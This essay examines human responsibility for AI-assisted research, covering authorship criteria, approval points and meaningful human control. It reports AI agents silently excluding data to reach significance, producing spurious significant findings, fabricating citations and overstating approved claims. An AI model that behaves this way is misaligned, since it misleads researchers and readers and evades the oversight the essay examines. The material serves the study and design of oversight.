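# Human Responsibility for AI-Assisted Research: Oversight, Audit Trails and Final Authorship

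## What an author answers for, and what changes when AI does the research

Human responsibility for AI-assisted research is the question of who answers for a scientific result when an AI system did some or most of the work behind it. AI systems now search the literature, write and run analysis code, prove theorems and draft papers, but under publishing rules a human author still answers for the result. The human's role is commonly described in three ways. A human in the loop approves, changes or rejects the work at fixed points before it continues. A human in control sets the aims and can understand, redirect and stop the work throughout. A human as final author adopts the finished paper and answers for it, whoever or whatever produced it. All three descriptions rely on the older idea of scientific authorship, which developed among people who worked with other people.

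### Credit and accountability

An author gets credit for a paper and is accountable for it. The credit matters because careers depend on it. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, point out that judging how good a piece of work is differs from deciding who deserves credit for it, and that universities and funders do both. When these institutions hire or promote someone, they use past papers to predict what that person will do next. Being accountable means that the author must explain the work to others and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

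In medicine the standard definition comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors that has published common rules for manuscripts since 1979. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the committee recommends four criteria:

1. a substantial contribution to conceiving or designing the study, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
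2. drafting the paper, or revising it critically for its intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version that the journal will publish;
4. agreement to be accountable for every aspect of the work, so that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation and a resolution.

An author has to meet all four criteria. Someone who only raised the money, supervised the group in a general way or polished the language belongs in the acknowledgements. The committee also anticipated that a team could misuse the criteria to exclude a colleague by never showing them the draft, so everyone who made a substantial contribution should get the chance to revise and approve it.

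The accountability criterion dates only from 2013. Some authors facing misconduct inquiries had replied that they took no part in the suspect portion of the study and that the investigators should ask someone else. ICMJE (2013) ruled out that reply by holding that a problem with the paper is a problem for each of its authors. The committee did not expect every author to have done or rechecked all the work. In its example, a clinician helped to design a study and looked after its patients, while co-authors supplied the statistical expertise. The clinician should know who ran the analysis, have full confidence in that colleague's work, and help to resolve any question about it. ICMJE (2026) also states that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results.

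The clinician's position is reasonable because the clinician is relying on a person. The statistician is also an author, has agreed to the same terms, has a reputation to lose, and can explain why the analysis left out certain patients. An AI system doing the statistician's work can also produce an explanation on request, sometimes a good one, but it hasn't agreed to any terms and loses nothing if the explanation is false. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* excludes AI systems from authorship and holds humans responsible for what they submit.

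AI-assisted work should not be compared with an ideal that human teams rarely reach. The philosopher Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, observes that in large medical collaborations there is often nobody, lead author included, who understands both the overall claim and how each component supports it. Levy finds problems with two readings of the accountability criterion. If authors must be able to vouch for the accuracy of the whole paper, a great many people who currently count as authors fail. If they need only be able to set up a procedure for checking it, the test is too easy, since a research coordinator with no part in the science could pass. ICMJE's clinician falls somewhere between these readings. Human teams do usually have someone behind each part who can defend it, though Levy mentions scientific models that have developed over so long that no one can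 now reconstruct how they reached their current form.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about AI and authorship tend to slide between four ideas.

Attributability, in its plainest sense, means that something came from a particular source. If a freezer fails overnight and samples are lost, the loss is attributable to the freezer, even though a freezer cannot give reasons for what it does. Philosophers often mean more than this by the word. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, counts it as one of three conceptions of moral responsibility. On this richer view, an attitude can reflect on who a person is even if the person has no reasons to offer for it, as when a mother cannot stop caring for a son who became a serial killer. In a dispute over a paper, the plain causal sense is usually the relevant one, and it applies to software as well as people.

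Answerability is the ability and duty to give reasons for a claim when someone challenges it. A doctoral student who analysed incomes on a logarithmic scale answers for the choice by explaining that a few very high incomes would otherwise dominate the analysis.

Accountability here means having to explain the work and take the consequences. A laboratory head whose technician invented some readings has to retract the paper and suffer the damage to the laboratory's reputation, even though the head did not invent them. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi complain in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* that people writing about AI often define the term too imprecisely.

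Legal liability is a duty that a court can enforce, typically a duty to pay. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for its workforce's negligence, so a university compensates a trial participant whom its staff negligently injured. Strict product liability similarly makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by their defective products. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites both doctrines and argues that most liability questions would map onto current practice as long as AI scientists work under oversight within established institutions.

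Philosophers disagree about how separate these ideas are. Smith (2012) borrowed Shoemaker's title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, to argue that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On this account, people are responsible for something if they can, in principle, be asked to justify it. They aren't responsible for their height, because they can be asked to explain it but not to justify it. Attributability without answerability is therefore not a form of responsibility, and accountability is answerability for breaking a specific moral obligation to others. Levy combines the ideas differently, describing those who take responsibility for a paper as the people who can stand behind its conclusions, deserve the credit and perhaps the blame, and are legally liable for it.

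The separation is worth keeping for research, whatever its standing in moral theory. A journal can make someone accountable by rule and a court can make someone liable, but neither can give a person reasons they don't have. Smith's test is whether it would make sense to demand reasons, and it does make sense to demand them from an author who turns out to have none.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an AI system cannot lose a job or a professional licence, go to prison, or compensate anyone it has harmed, so accountability and liability stay with people and institutions. The paper also rejects placing all of that responsibility on the scientist who gives final approval. A model's developer may know of a systematic flaw that its users cannot see, and a university may permit a system without providing adequate oversight.

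### What AI agents do in research in 2026

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a research project on its own. For example, a coding agent such as Claude Code opens the data files, writes a program, runs it, reads the output and chooses what to try next, whereas a chatbot answers one question at a time.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developments up to June 2026 and found AI in use at every stage of the research cycle. It is used to generate ideas, review literature, run experiments, make figures, draft papers, peer-review them, reply to reviewers, and produce slides and posters. One system, The AI Scientist, generated complete papers for roughly $15 each. Another, FARS, ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers. These figures don't measure quality, but Castellacci and colleagues cite a fully AI-generated manuscript that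 human reviewers scored highly enough for acceptance at a 2025 machine-learning workshop.

Ordinary researchers delegate less than this, and they delegate analysis before prose. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March. It found that 81% had used generative AI in their research and 20% used coding agents more than once a week, including 39% of economists and 4% of education researchers. Almost all of the agent users (97%) had AI write code for analysing data, whereas only about a third of all AI users had ever let it draft text. Respondents had signed up for a study that offered access to Claude, which probably inflated the figures, though use has had most of a year to spread since then. The tendency to delegate analysis before prose matters more than the exact figures, because readers see all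 of a paper's prose but see its analysis only through a few tables and a paragraph on methods.

*AutoResearch AI*, a survey from May 2026, grades research workflows by autonomy, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where AI completes routine research without needing them. It places even systems that go from idea to manuscript at L2, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", because researchers still have to judge whether the results are valid and acceptable. The grade depends on who has the authority to verify the results, which a researcher can have without ever using it.

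### An invented example: the tutoring study

In a hypothetical case, a researcher gives an agent data on 1,000 pupils and asks whether tutoring raised test scores. With all 1,000 pupils included, p is 0.09. The agent drops 60 pupils without saying so, and p falls to 0.03. The agent then drafts the paper around the lower p-value, and the researcher reads the draft and approves it.

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one in the data if tutoring had no effect. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, so the missing 60 pupils turn an inconclusive study into a positive one. This can happen even if their scores were only slightly low. Suppose that half the pupils had tutoring, that scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 15 points, and that tutored pupils did 1.6 points better on average. Then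 p is about 0.09. Removing 60 tutored pupils whose average was 4 points below the tutored group's widens the gap to about 2.1 points and lowers p to about 0.03, and the remaining scores would not look odd to anyone checking them.

The exclusion may even be right, perhaps because those 60 pupils changed schools in the autumn and hardly attended a session. But what the p-value means depends on how the exclusion was chosen. If an analyst fixes the analysis before looking at the data and tutoring has no effect, p will be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, explain that this guarantee can fail once an agent picks the analysis after inspecting the data, even if it only tries a few versions and looks at them without seeking a favourable result. With 20 independent tries on data that contain no effect, the chance of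 at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Different analyses of one dataset overlap, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 5%.

Agents do behave in this way, at least under some instructions. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. That request invites selection, and the tutoring researcher asked a more neutral question. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that stating a prior belief, without requesting a particular result, was enough to pull an agent's analysis towards that belief. A researcher who mentions in passing that tutoring probably works may have the same effect. An agent's own precautions are not a safeguard either. In Gunsilius and colleagues'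 reanalysis of real data on immigration and support for welfare, one agent explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

The closest real parallel comes from Meta, where staff built an agent to help with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, found that in a number of sessions the agent recommended removing readings on unfavourable days. Some of the experimenters had more or less asked for this. But they could see the recommendation and refuse it, whereas the tutoring researcher never sees one.

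This researcher can claim to meet all four ICMJE criteria, having supplied the question and the data, reviewed the draft, approved it and agreed to be accountable. The exclusion is attributable to the agent. The researcher is accountable for it to the journal, and the university might be liable if it led to a harm that the law recognised. But the researcher lacks answerability, because if someone asks why 60 pupils are absent from the analysis, the researcher has no reason to give and did not know until then that there was anything to explain.

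Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, holds that a contributor has real responsibility for a scientific claim only while they keep enough access to the reasons behind it. Otherwise, their responsibility is nominal. By that standard, the researcher's approval was nominal. The harder question throughout is what would make this researcher responsible in more than name.

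## Human in the loop: approval points in a research workflow

The tutoring researcher made one decision about the work, after the agent had already dropped the pupils. Requiring the agent to stop earlier and wait for the researcher's permission might have helped, depending on where it had to stop and what the researcher saw there.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

People debating autonomous weapons used "in the loop" and "on the loop" before the terms spread to AI policy. A common reference for AI in general is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group the Commission had set up. The guidelines list three approaches to oversight, which the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines. Human in the loop means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system. Human on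 the loop means that people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. Human in command means that people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), still uses all three terms. It describes human in the loop as an arrangement where the AI suggests an action and a person validates or corrects it before anything happens.

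The Commission adds that intervening in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A research agent analysing a dataset, for example, chooses how to read the file, how to handle blank cells, which variables to combine and which error to fix first. A researcher who had to approve each choice might as well do the analysis alone. Designers therefore require approval at only a few points, which makes the meaning of "in the loop" less clear.

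Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a person as in the loop of a process if the process can produce no output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. An older scale of automation levels places the two at adjacent levels. At level five the computer acts if a person approves, and at level six it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. If the researcher is away at lunch, the work waits at level five but continues at level six once that time runs out.

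Under this definition, even a routine signature counts as a gate if it is compulsory, so a person can be in the loop without having looked at what they approve. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) sets a stricter standard, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions rather than a formality.

A person's position also depends on how one divides the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, and can influence the braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand. A researcher can similarly be in the loop for publishing a paper and out of the loop for choosing its sample. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*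 (2025) notes that *out of the loop* is the usual term for systems that run without direct human input.

### What happens at an approval point

At an approval point, the agent stops and submits something for review, such as a research question, a plan, a table of results or a section of text. In the simplest designs, the approver can only accept or reject it. Other designs also let the approver edit it or request another attempt. The system then records the decision, and rejected work usually goes back to an earlier stage.

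What the approver sees can matter more than how many options they have. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement independently of the system from people who form it through the system. A researcher who opens the data file and counts the rows is judging independently, while one who reads the agent's summary is judging through the system. Both are equally in the loop, but if the summary omits an exclusion, only the researcher who counted the rows has a chance of noticing.

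### HLER: two approval points

*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), short for Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research, describes a system that divides empirical economics research among seven AI agents. The agents first inspect a dataset and propose questions that its variables could answer. The system then stops, and the researcher picks a question or asks for another round under different constraints. Next, the agents gather and merge the data, run the regressions, and write and review the paper. The reviewing agent can send the paper back for more analysis. The system stops again when the draft is finished, and the researcher decides whether the draft is credible and interesting enough to release.

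Most of the choices that determine what the results mean are made between those two stops. In Zhu and Wang's case study, on the work of rural women in China, the analysis used 19,466 of the survey's 57,203 observations, about a third. Much of that cut may be justified, since most of the urban sample is of little relevance to a study of rural women, but the workflow did not require anyone to approve it. Researchers were able to adjust the sample restrictions in two of the 14 test runs, because the regressions had failed and the system had halted.

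The first approval point did not filter out much in the case study either. The researcher chose a question about the "occupational gender gap among rural women". Read literally, the question makes no sense, because nobody can measure a gap between women and men among women alone.

Zhu and Wang tested how the system generates questions. Two researchers judged 69 of 79 questions feasible (87%) when the agents had inspected the dataset first, compared with 34 of 82 (41%) when the model had only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field. Twelve of the 14 runs ended in a complete paper. Average scores rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 over successive drafts, though the same model wrote and scored the papers. None of these results shows whether the approval points helped, because Zhu and Wang did not run a version without them.

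Zhu and Wang also acknowledge the risk of p-hacking, in which a researcher has the system test many questions and reports only the one with a significant result. HLER logs every candidate question and intermediate result, which would let someone else discover the unreported tests, but Zhu and Wang say this does not solve the problem.

### BLAZE: five checkpoints and a record of each decision

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) present BLAZE, a system for computational research, in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*. It has five checkpoints: topic, idea, experiment, submission, and ethics and authorship. They represent a project as linked records of its question, hypotheses, plan, evidence, claims and human approvals. Each step is valid only if it preserves the documented origin of the material, updates the relevant records and meets the standard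 for the current phase. If the evidence is insufficient or an objection is still open, the project returns to an earlier stage.

Each human decision leaves a record of who made it, when and why, what the approval covers, and which version of the work the person approved. The record also includes a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.

Before an experiment starts, an approved plan fixes the data, the method and the statistical analysis. A person must approve any departure from it, such as dropping a pupil from the data. This rule is separate from the experiment checkpoint, which Yao and colleagues use to review computing cost, sensitive data and the use of resources. They also note that filtering and preprocessing help determine what a score means, so the data record has to cover both.

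Yao and colleagues have demonstrated BLAZE but have not tested its checkpoints. They report two case studies and a comparison of the files that four research systems left behind, and they state that this evidence does not establish a general improvement in reliability, efficiency or quality. The scores in the comparison came from a single AI assessment, which gave BLAZE 23 points out of 25 for delivery and governance of evidence, one fewer than a rival system, ARIS. Yao and colleagues also plan a randomised trial with 50 students, but when the paper came out they had no ethics approval and had not started recruiting. If it goes ahead, the trial will test whether AI feedback helps people to review manuscripts, not whether the five checkpoints catch errors.

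### Paper Pilot: approval section by section

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026), a set of instructions for a general AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude, places approval points much closer together. It requires the "manuscript owner" to approve the scope, the literature, the method, the evidence, the claims, the response to any AI reviewer, each section and the final release. Each of the eight approvals has conditions that block progress. Evidence approval, for example, fails if a number has no support or nobody can trace a figure to its source.

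After drafting a section, the model labels each claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information. The owner can then approve the section, approve it with minor edits, send it back for redrafting, or reject it. Rejecting a section removes it or requires a new outline. AI reviewers may comment, but only the owner can decide whether the science is valid, the method is adequate, the evidence is sufficient and the manuscript is ready.

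Jha and colleagues demonstrate the workflow by using it to write their own paper. Their summary of the log lists the owner's input before the related-work section as "Continue command", and six of its nine entries record the outcome at the gate only as "Drafted". The project's online repository holds fuller approval records, but the summary reads more like someone asking a chatbot for the next section than like a series of decisions about evidence.

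Their experiments tested drafting rules given to the model, with no person approving anything. They asked two older OpenAI models to write literature reviews on six subtopics but supplied sources for only four. GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of 135 citations (25%) without the rules and none of 60 with them. Across both models, the reviews explicitly marked missing evidence for 88 of 90 subtopics without sources when the rules were used, and for none of 90 when they were not.

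Two smaller, preliminary tests are more directly relevant to approval. In one, the model had marked the gaps correctly, and the user then replied that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o-mini filled 26 of 36 gaps with citations from outside the permitted set, a few of them invented. GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24 gaps and otherwise asked for suitable papers. An approver who rejects a draft because it has gaps may therefore get back a worse one, with the gaps filled by citations that are not permitted or not real. It is safer for the approver to say what evidence is missing and to allow the answer that there isn't any.

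In the other test, Jha and colleagues gave the models an approved paragraph, based on made-up data, and asked them to polish it. Without the rules, all 45 revisions strengthened the claims in some way, for instance by removing a cautious phrase. With the rules, 28 of 45 still did. Approval therefore needs to apply to a specific version of the text, as it does in BLAZE, because a later edit that looks cosmetic can change what the paper claims.

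### What the approver answers for

Someone who approves a step is responsible for letting it pass. In HLER, a critic can fairly ask the researcher why the question was worth pursuing and why the paper was fit to release. It is less obvious that the researcher is also responsible for the cut from 57,203 observations to 19,466.

One argument for holding the researcher responsible is that the final approval covers everything in the paper. The researcher could have asked how the agents chose the sample, and a journal would not accept ignorance as an excuse. If approvers were responsible only for what the system showed them, they could reduce their responsibility by arranging to see less. But, as in the tutoring study, a researcher who never had reasons for a choice does not gain them by signing.

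Both arguments are right, but about different things. The final approver is accountable for the whole paper, yet may not be able to give the reason why the sample excluded certain people. Whatever the agent did, the approver must still explain why they released the paper without knowing whom it excluded, because that was their own conduct.

BLAZE's record of what each approval covers can help an inquiry establish that somebody approved a computing budget but not a change to the sample. It could also let people revive the excuse, which the medical editors ruled out in 2013, that the suspect part was someone else's work. In a human team someone else usually had done it, but between two approval points there may be only software. Whoever decides where the agent stops therefore also decides which choices a person will answer for. That may be the head of the laboratory or the tool's developer,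 and neither is necessarily the person who clicks "approve".

### Where the tutoring study needed a stop

In the tutoring study, dropping 60 of the 1,000 pupils lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.03. The table shows what the researcher would have learned if the workflow had stopped for approval at different points.

| Where the agent stops | What the researcher sees | Does it expose the missing pupils? |
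|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Whether tutoring raised test scores | No. The agent has not opened the data. |
| Analysis plan | A comparison of all 1,000 pupils | Not by itself, but a later exclusion would break the plan. |
| Prepared data, before the first analysis | A file with 1,000 pupils | No. The agent has not dropped anyone yet. |
| Any later change to the sample | 1,000 pupils before, 940 after, and the agent's reason | Yes. |
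| Results, before drafting | p = 0.03 | Only if the results include the number of pupils and the researcher compares it with 1,000. |
| Finished paper | A draft built around p = 0.03 | Only if the draft gives the number of pupils and the researcher notices. |

Requiring approval of the prepared data would have failed in this study, because the researcher would have approved the right file before the agent changed it. Agents move back and forth between cleaning and analysing data, so an approval point at a fixed stage can come too early. It works better to require approval whenever a particular event occurs, in this case any change to the sample.

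HLER pauses for approval of the question and the finished paper, so it could easily miss the exclusion. Paper Pilot's evidence approval blocks numbers that have no source, but it would let 0.03 through because the agent did calculate it. BLAZE's rule about departures from the plan fits the case best, but it would work only if the plan had specified all 1,000 pupils and something other than the agent's judgement detected the change. A few lines of code could detect the drop from 1,000 to 940, which an agent might regard as routine cleaning.

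The exclusion may still be wrong even when the researcher can see it. Suppose the researcher sees the request, learns that the 60 pupils changed schools in the autumn, and approves it. The researcher can now explain the choice and answer for it. But the agent already had the result for all 1,000 pupils when it proposed the exclusion, and approval cannot restore the 5% limit on false positives that a plan fixed in advance would have given. The researcher should see the analyses with and without the 60 pupils before deciding, and the paper should report both p-values.

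### The price of each stop

HLER produces a paper in 20 to 25 minutes for about a dollar. The final draft in the case study ran to 7,282 words, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute, so reading it once without checking anything takes longer than producing it. Yao and colleagues observe that automation reduces the cost of producing research papers but not the cost of deciding whether they are reliable.

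Adding approval points leaves less time for each one. Suppose a researcher can spare an hour for each paper. HLER requires two decisions, so each gets half an hour. Under Paper Pilot, a paper with six sections needs at least 13 approvals, six for the sections and seven for the other gates, which leaves less than five minutes for each. Jha and colleagues did not measure the owner's workload. If requests come faster than anyone can examine them, the approver may start approving them without looking, and each step will still be recorded as approved by a named person. An extra approval point can then do harm by giving the impression that someone examined a choice when no one did.

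Approval points also differ in how much effort they take. Comparing 940 with 1,000 takes a few seconds, while finding the same discrepancy in a long draft could take half an hour and might not happen at all. Approval points are best placed where a choice can change the meaning of the result, would be hard to spot later and is easy to show. In a study like this one, the analysis plan and any later change to the sample or the outcome measure need approval more than the format of a file or the layout of a graph. This is a judgement from the example, since none of the three papers compared different numbers or placements of approval points.

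The Commission's 2019 communication offers a sensible principle for choices that no one approves: the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Some of that testing can run without pausing the workflow. If the software had automatically repeated the analysis on all 1,000 pupils and printed the result beside the one the agent selected, the researcher would have seen 0.09 next to 0.03 when reading the draft.

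## Human in control: when oversight gives real power over the work

A researcher can approve every paper an AI agent produces and still have little influence over the research. Suppose the tutoring researcher uses a service that releases nothing until someone clicks "approve". It shows the finished draft but deletes the data files and code behind it. If the researcher clicks "reject", the agent rewrites the text but still bases it on the same 940 pupils. The researcher is in the loop, but cannot find out that pupils are missing or add them back to the analysis.

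A researcher is in control of the work if they set its aims and can understand, redirect and stop it. They do not need to approve each step. A researcher who specifies the sample beforehand, gets an alert if it changes and can rerun the analysis has more control over the result than one who approves 13 steps by reading text alone.

Military ethicists faced the same problem earlier. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) quote the example of an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The operator may lack the information or options to do anything else, or may influence one part of the process while a more important part runs without them. Even someone whose decisions affect the outcome may lack control if they misjudge what the system can do.

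### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account builds on a theory about people's responsibility for their own actions. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) illustrates the theory with a driver who steers right, unaware that the car's steering is faulty. The car goes right, but it would have done so even if the driver had turned the wheel left. The driver has guidance control, because they steered the car to the right in the normal way, but lacks regulative control, the power to make it go somewhere else.

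Fischer argues that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. In another of his examples, a man sees a child struggling in the water and jumps in. If he had considered walking on, overwhelming guilt would have forced him to jump in anyway. He deserves praise for the rescue, even though he could not have done otherwise.

Guidance control requires that the action come from a way of deciding (a "mechanism") that responds to reasons and is the person's own.

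Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, consider how responsive to reasons the mechanism has to be. Strong responsiveness, which requires that the person would recognise any sufficient reason to act differently and act on it, is too demanding because weak-willed people fail the test but are still responsible for what they do. Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the person would act differently for a good reason. This is too weak a test, since someone whom only one bizarre reason could move would pass. They settle on moderate responsiveness, which requires a coherent pattern in the reasons a person recognises but is less strict about whether the person acts on them.

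The ownership requirement concerns the person's past. In *Taking Responsibility* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, describes this as coming to believe, typically through moral education, that one's choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them with praise or blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin and so cannot blame the coin for the outcome. A researcher who knowingly lets an agent choose the sample is in much the same position.

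Fischer extends the theory from actions to their consequences. A person has guidance control of a consequence only if acting differently would have changed it. In AI-assisted research, the action might be typing an instruction and the consequence a number in the paper. If the agent would have dropped the 60 pupils even when told to keep everyone, the researcher did not have guidance control of the p-value.

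### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Good results do not prove that a system does this. In one example, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and makes no mistakes on new pictures. But it is actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would classify a husky in the snow as a wolf.

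The tutoring agent might have a similar fault. It may be dropping pupils because doing so lowers the p-value, much as the classifier responds to snow, rather than because they hardly attended their sessions. A researcher could test this by running the agent many times on copies of the data, with the scores altered so that dropping those pupils raises the p-value. If attendance is the reason, the agent should still drop them. The agent that favoured significant results in Gunsilius and colleagues' immigration data would probably fail this test.

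An agent can also follow every small instruction and miss the point of the work. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on a single action, from distal reasons such as plans, values and professional commitments. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly but ignore its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Human assistants pick up many distal reasons through training and conversation, and a supervisor can ask whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither method is reliable with an AI agent, so people have to state those reasons beforehand.

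Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a gap in responsibility even though everyone means well.

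The same gap could easily arise in research. A developer may know that an agent sometimes drops data but consider the paper the researcher's responsibility. The researcher may accept that responsibility but believe the agent never alters the sample.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose a duty to check a system before relying on it. A pilot, for example, should establish, personally or through inspectors, that an aircraft's automatic systems will let the pilot do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but did not may be responsible for a later accident, even if by then they could no longer prevent it. Designers should not make such checks unduly difficult. A researcher might check before starting whether the agent reports exclusions.

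This account is limited as a guide to authorship because it doesn't require good aims. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and so is a researcher who asks an agent for any significant result and gets one. The account also doesn't specify whose reasons the system must track, so they could be a designer's or policymaker's rather than the user's. If a company built an agent to produce publishable papers, the agent might be under the company's meaningful control while the named author had almost no control over it.

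### Control without watching every step

Baum and colleagues give the example of a research-group lead whose AI agent sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If the lead had to approve every item, there would be little point in using the agent, but reviewing only the overall pattern would be too coarse to protect an unpublished result or something a student said in confidence.

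They propose that the lead exercise control mainly before and after the agent acts. The lead first writes what they call a normative agenda, which contains rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must refer a matter back. Afterwards the lead inspects the logs and the agent's stated justifications, then revises the agenda. In the tutoring study, the agenda might tell the agent to keep every pupil, to stop before changing the sample or the outcome measure, and to report every analysis it ran.

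Baum and colleagues identify failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The tutoring researcher might forget to mention exclusions, the software might turn a sensible rule into a poor instruction, the agent might break the rule, or the researcher might never open the log. Where to look for responsibility depends on which failure occurred.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also holds that people can stay in control without following every result. But in the runs it describes, the agents chose the problems. It warns that when agents both do the research and review it, nobody considers whether a result should exist or be made public unless people build in a step for that. Its example is a drug-discovery model that someone redirected to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours the model proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including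 known nerve agents, and checking whether the predictions were correct would not have settled whether anyone should have made them.

### Stoyanov and Ilieva's rule for publishing a claim

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, set a condition for presenting a claim produced with a large language model (LLM). For each claim g, they define:

- O(g), its provenance, which runs from 0 if people did all the work to 1 if LLMs did all of it;
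- V(g), its verification, which is 1 if the required human-controlled check is complete and 0 if it is not;
- P(g), its presentation, which is 1 if the authors present the claim as scientifically warranted and 0 if they do not;
- R(g), the set of identifiable people who take responsibility for presenting it, which can never include an LLM.

The rule is:

P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

Authors may present a claim as warranted only if the check is complete and at least one person takes responsibility for the claim. This condition does not depend on provenance, so a claim made entirely by AI has to meet the same standard as one made entirely by people. The people who take responsibility, R(g), also commit to understanding the essential evidence and reasoning well enough to explain and defend the claim. This commitment is close to authorial warrant.

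V(g) = 1 means that someone finished the check, but the claim could still be false. The check has to suit the claim, and might involve rerunning a calculation, reading the cited sources or examining a proof.

Stoyanov and Ilieva describe the researcher's control as a plan-do-check-act cycle. The researcher plans by framing the problem and choosing an approach. People or AI systems then do the work. The researcher checks the methods, evidence and candidate claims, then acts by accepting the result, correcting it, repeating the work, changing direction or giving up. The researcher can delegate the work itself but must keep control of the other three stages and be able to return from checking to planning. HLER, the economics system, does not pause for a check of the sample between the choice of question and the finished draft.

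They call this guidance control, after Fischer and Ravizza, but they require more than the original theory does. Their researcher must be able to intervene, correct errors and reject results, which Fischer would call regulative control. The driver with faulty steering would not meet this requirement. The stricter requirement suits research because Fischer's theory is about who is responsible for what happened, while readers of a paper also need someone who could have stopped an error.

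#### Three claims from the tutoring data

Stoyanov and Ilieva use three abstract claims, g₁, g₂ and g₃, which an LLM generated and a researcher has checked. Claims from the tutoring study can serve as concrete examples.

Let g₁ be the claim that, among all 1,000 pupils, those with tutoring scored 1.6 points higher on average, with p = 0.09. The researcher reruns the analysis from the original file and confirms the claim. V(g₁) = 1, and the researcher judges the support good. They may set P(g₁) = 1 and take responsibility, so that R(g₁) contains their name, or decide not to publish.

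Let g₂ be the claim that tutoring raised scores, based on 940 pupils and p = 0.03. The check shows that the agent excluded pupils who changed schools and that the claim lacks sufficient support. V(g₂) is still 1 because the check is complete, but the researcher cannot present the claim as it stands. They could limit the claim to pupils who stayed at the same school. This revised claim, g₂′, would need its own check, including whether the agent dropped tutored pupils who changed schools but kept untutored ones.

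The check of the claim that tutoring did not help pupils who changed schools (g₃) is complete, but the assessment is mixed. The 60 excluded pupils scored on average 2.4 points below the untutored pupils, but chance could easily produce that gap (p is about 0.24), and a fairer comparison would be with untutored pupils who also changed schools. The researcher may still report the observation if they state its limits and take responsibility for it.

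#### What the rule lets through

The formula alone would not stop the researcher from publishing g₂. If they present it anyway and sign their name, then V(g₂) = 1, R(g₂) is not empty, and the condition holds. Stoyanov and Ilieva acknowledge that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The researcher rules out g₂ by judging the evidence, a step the formula leaves out.

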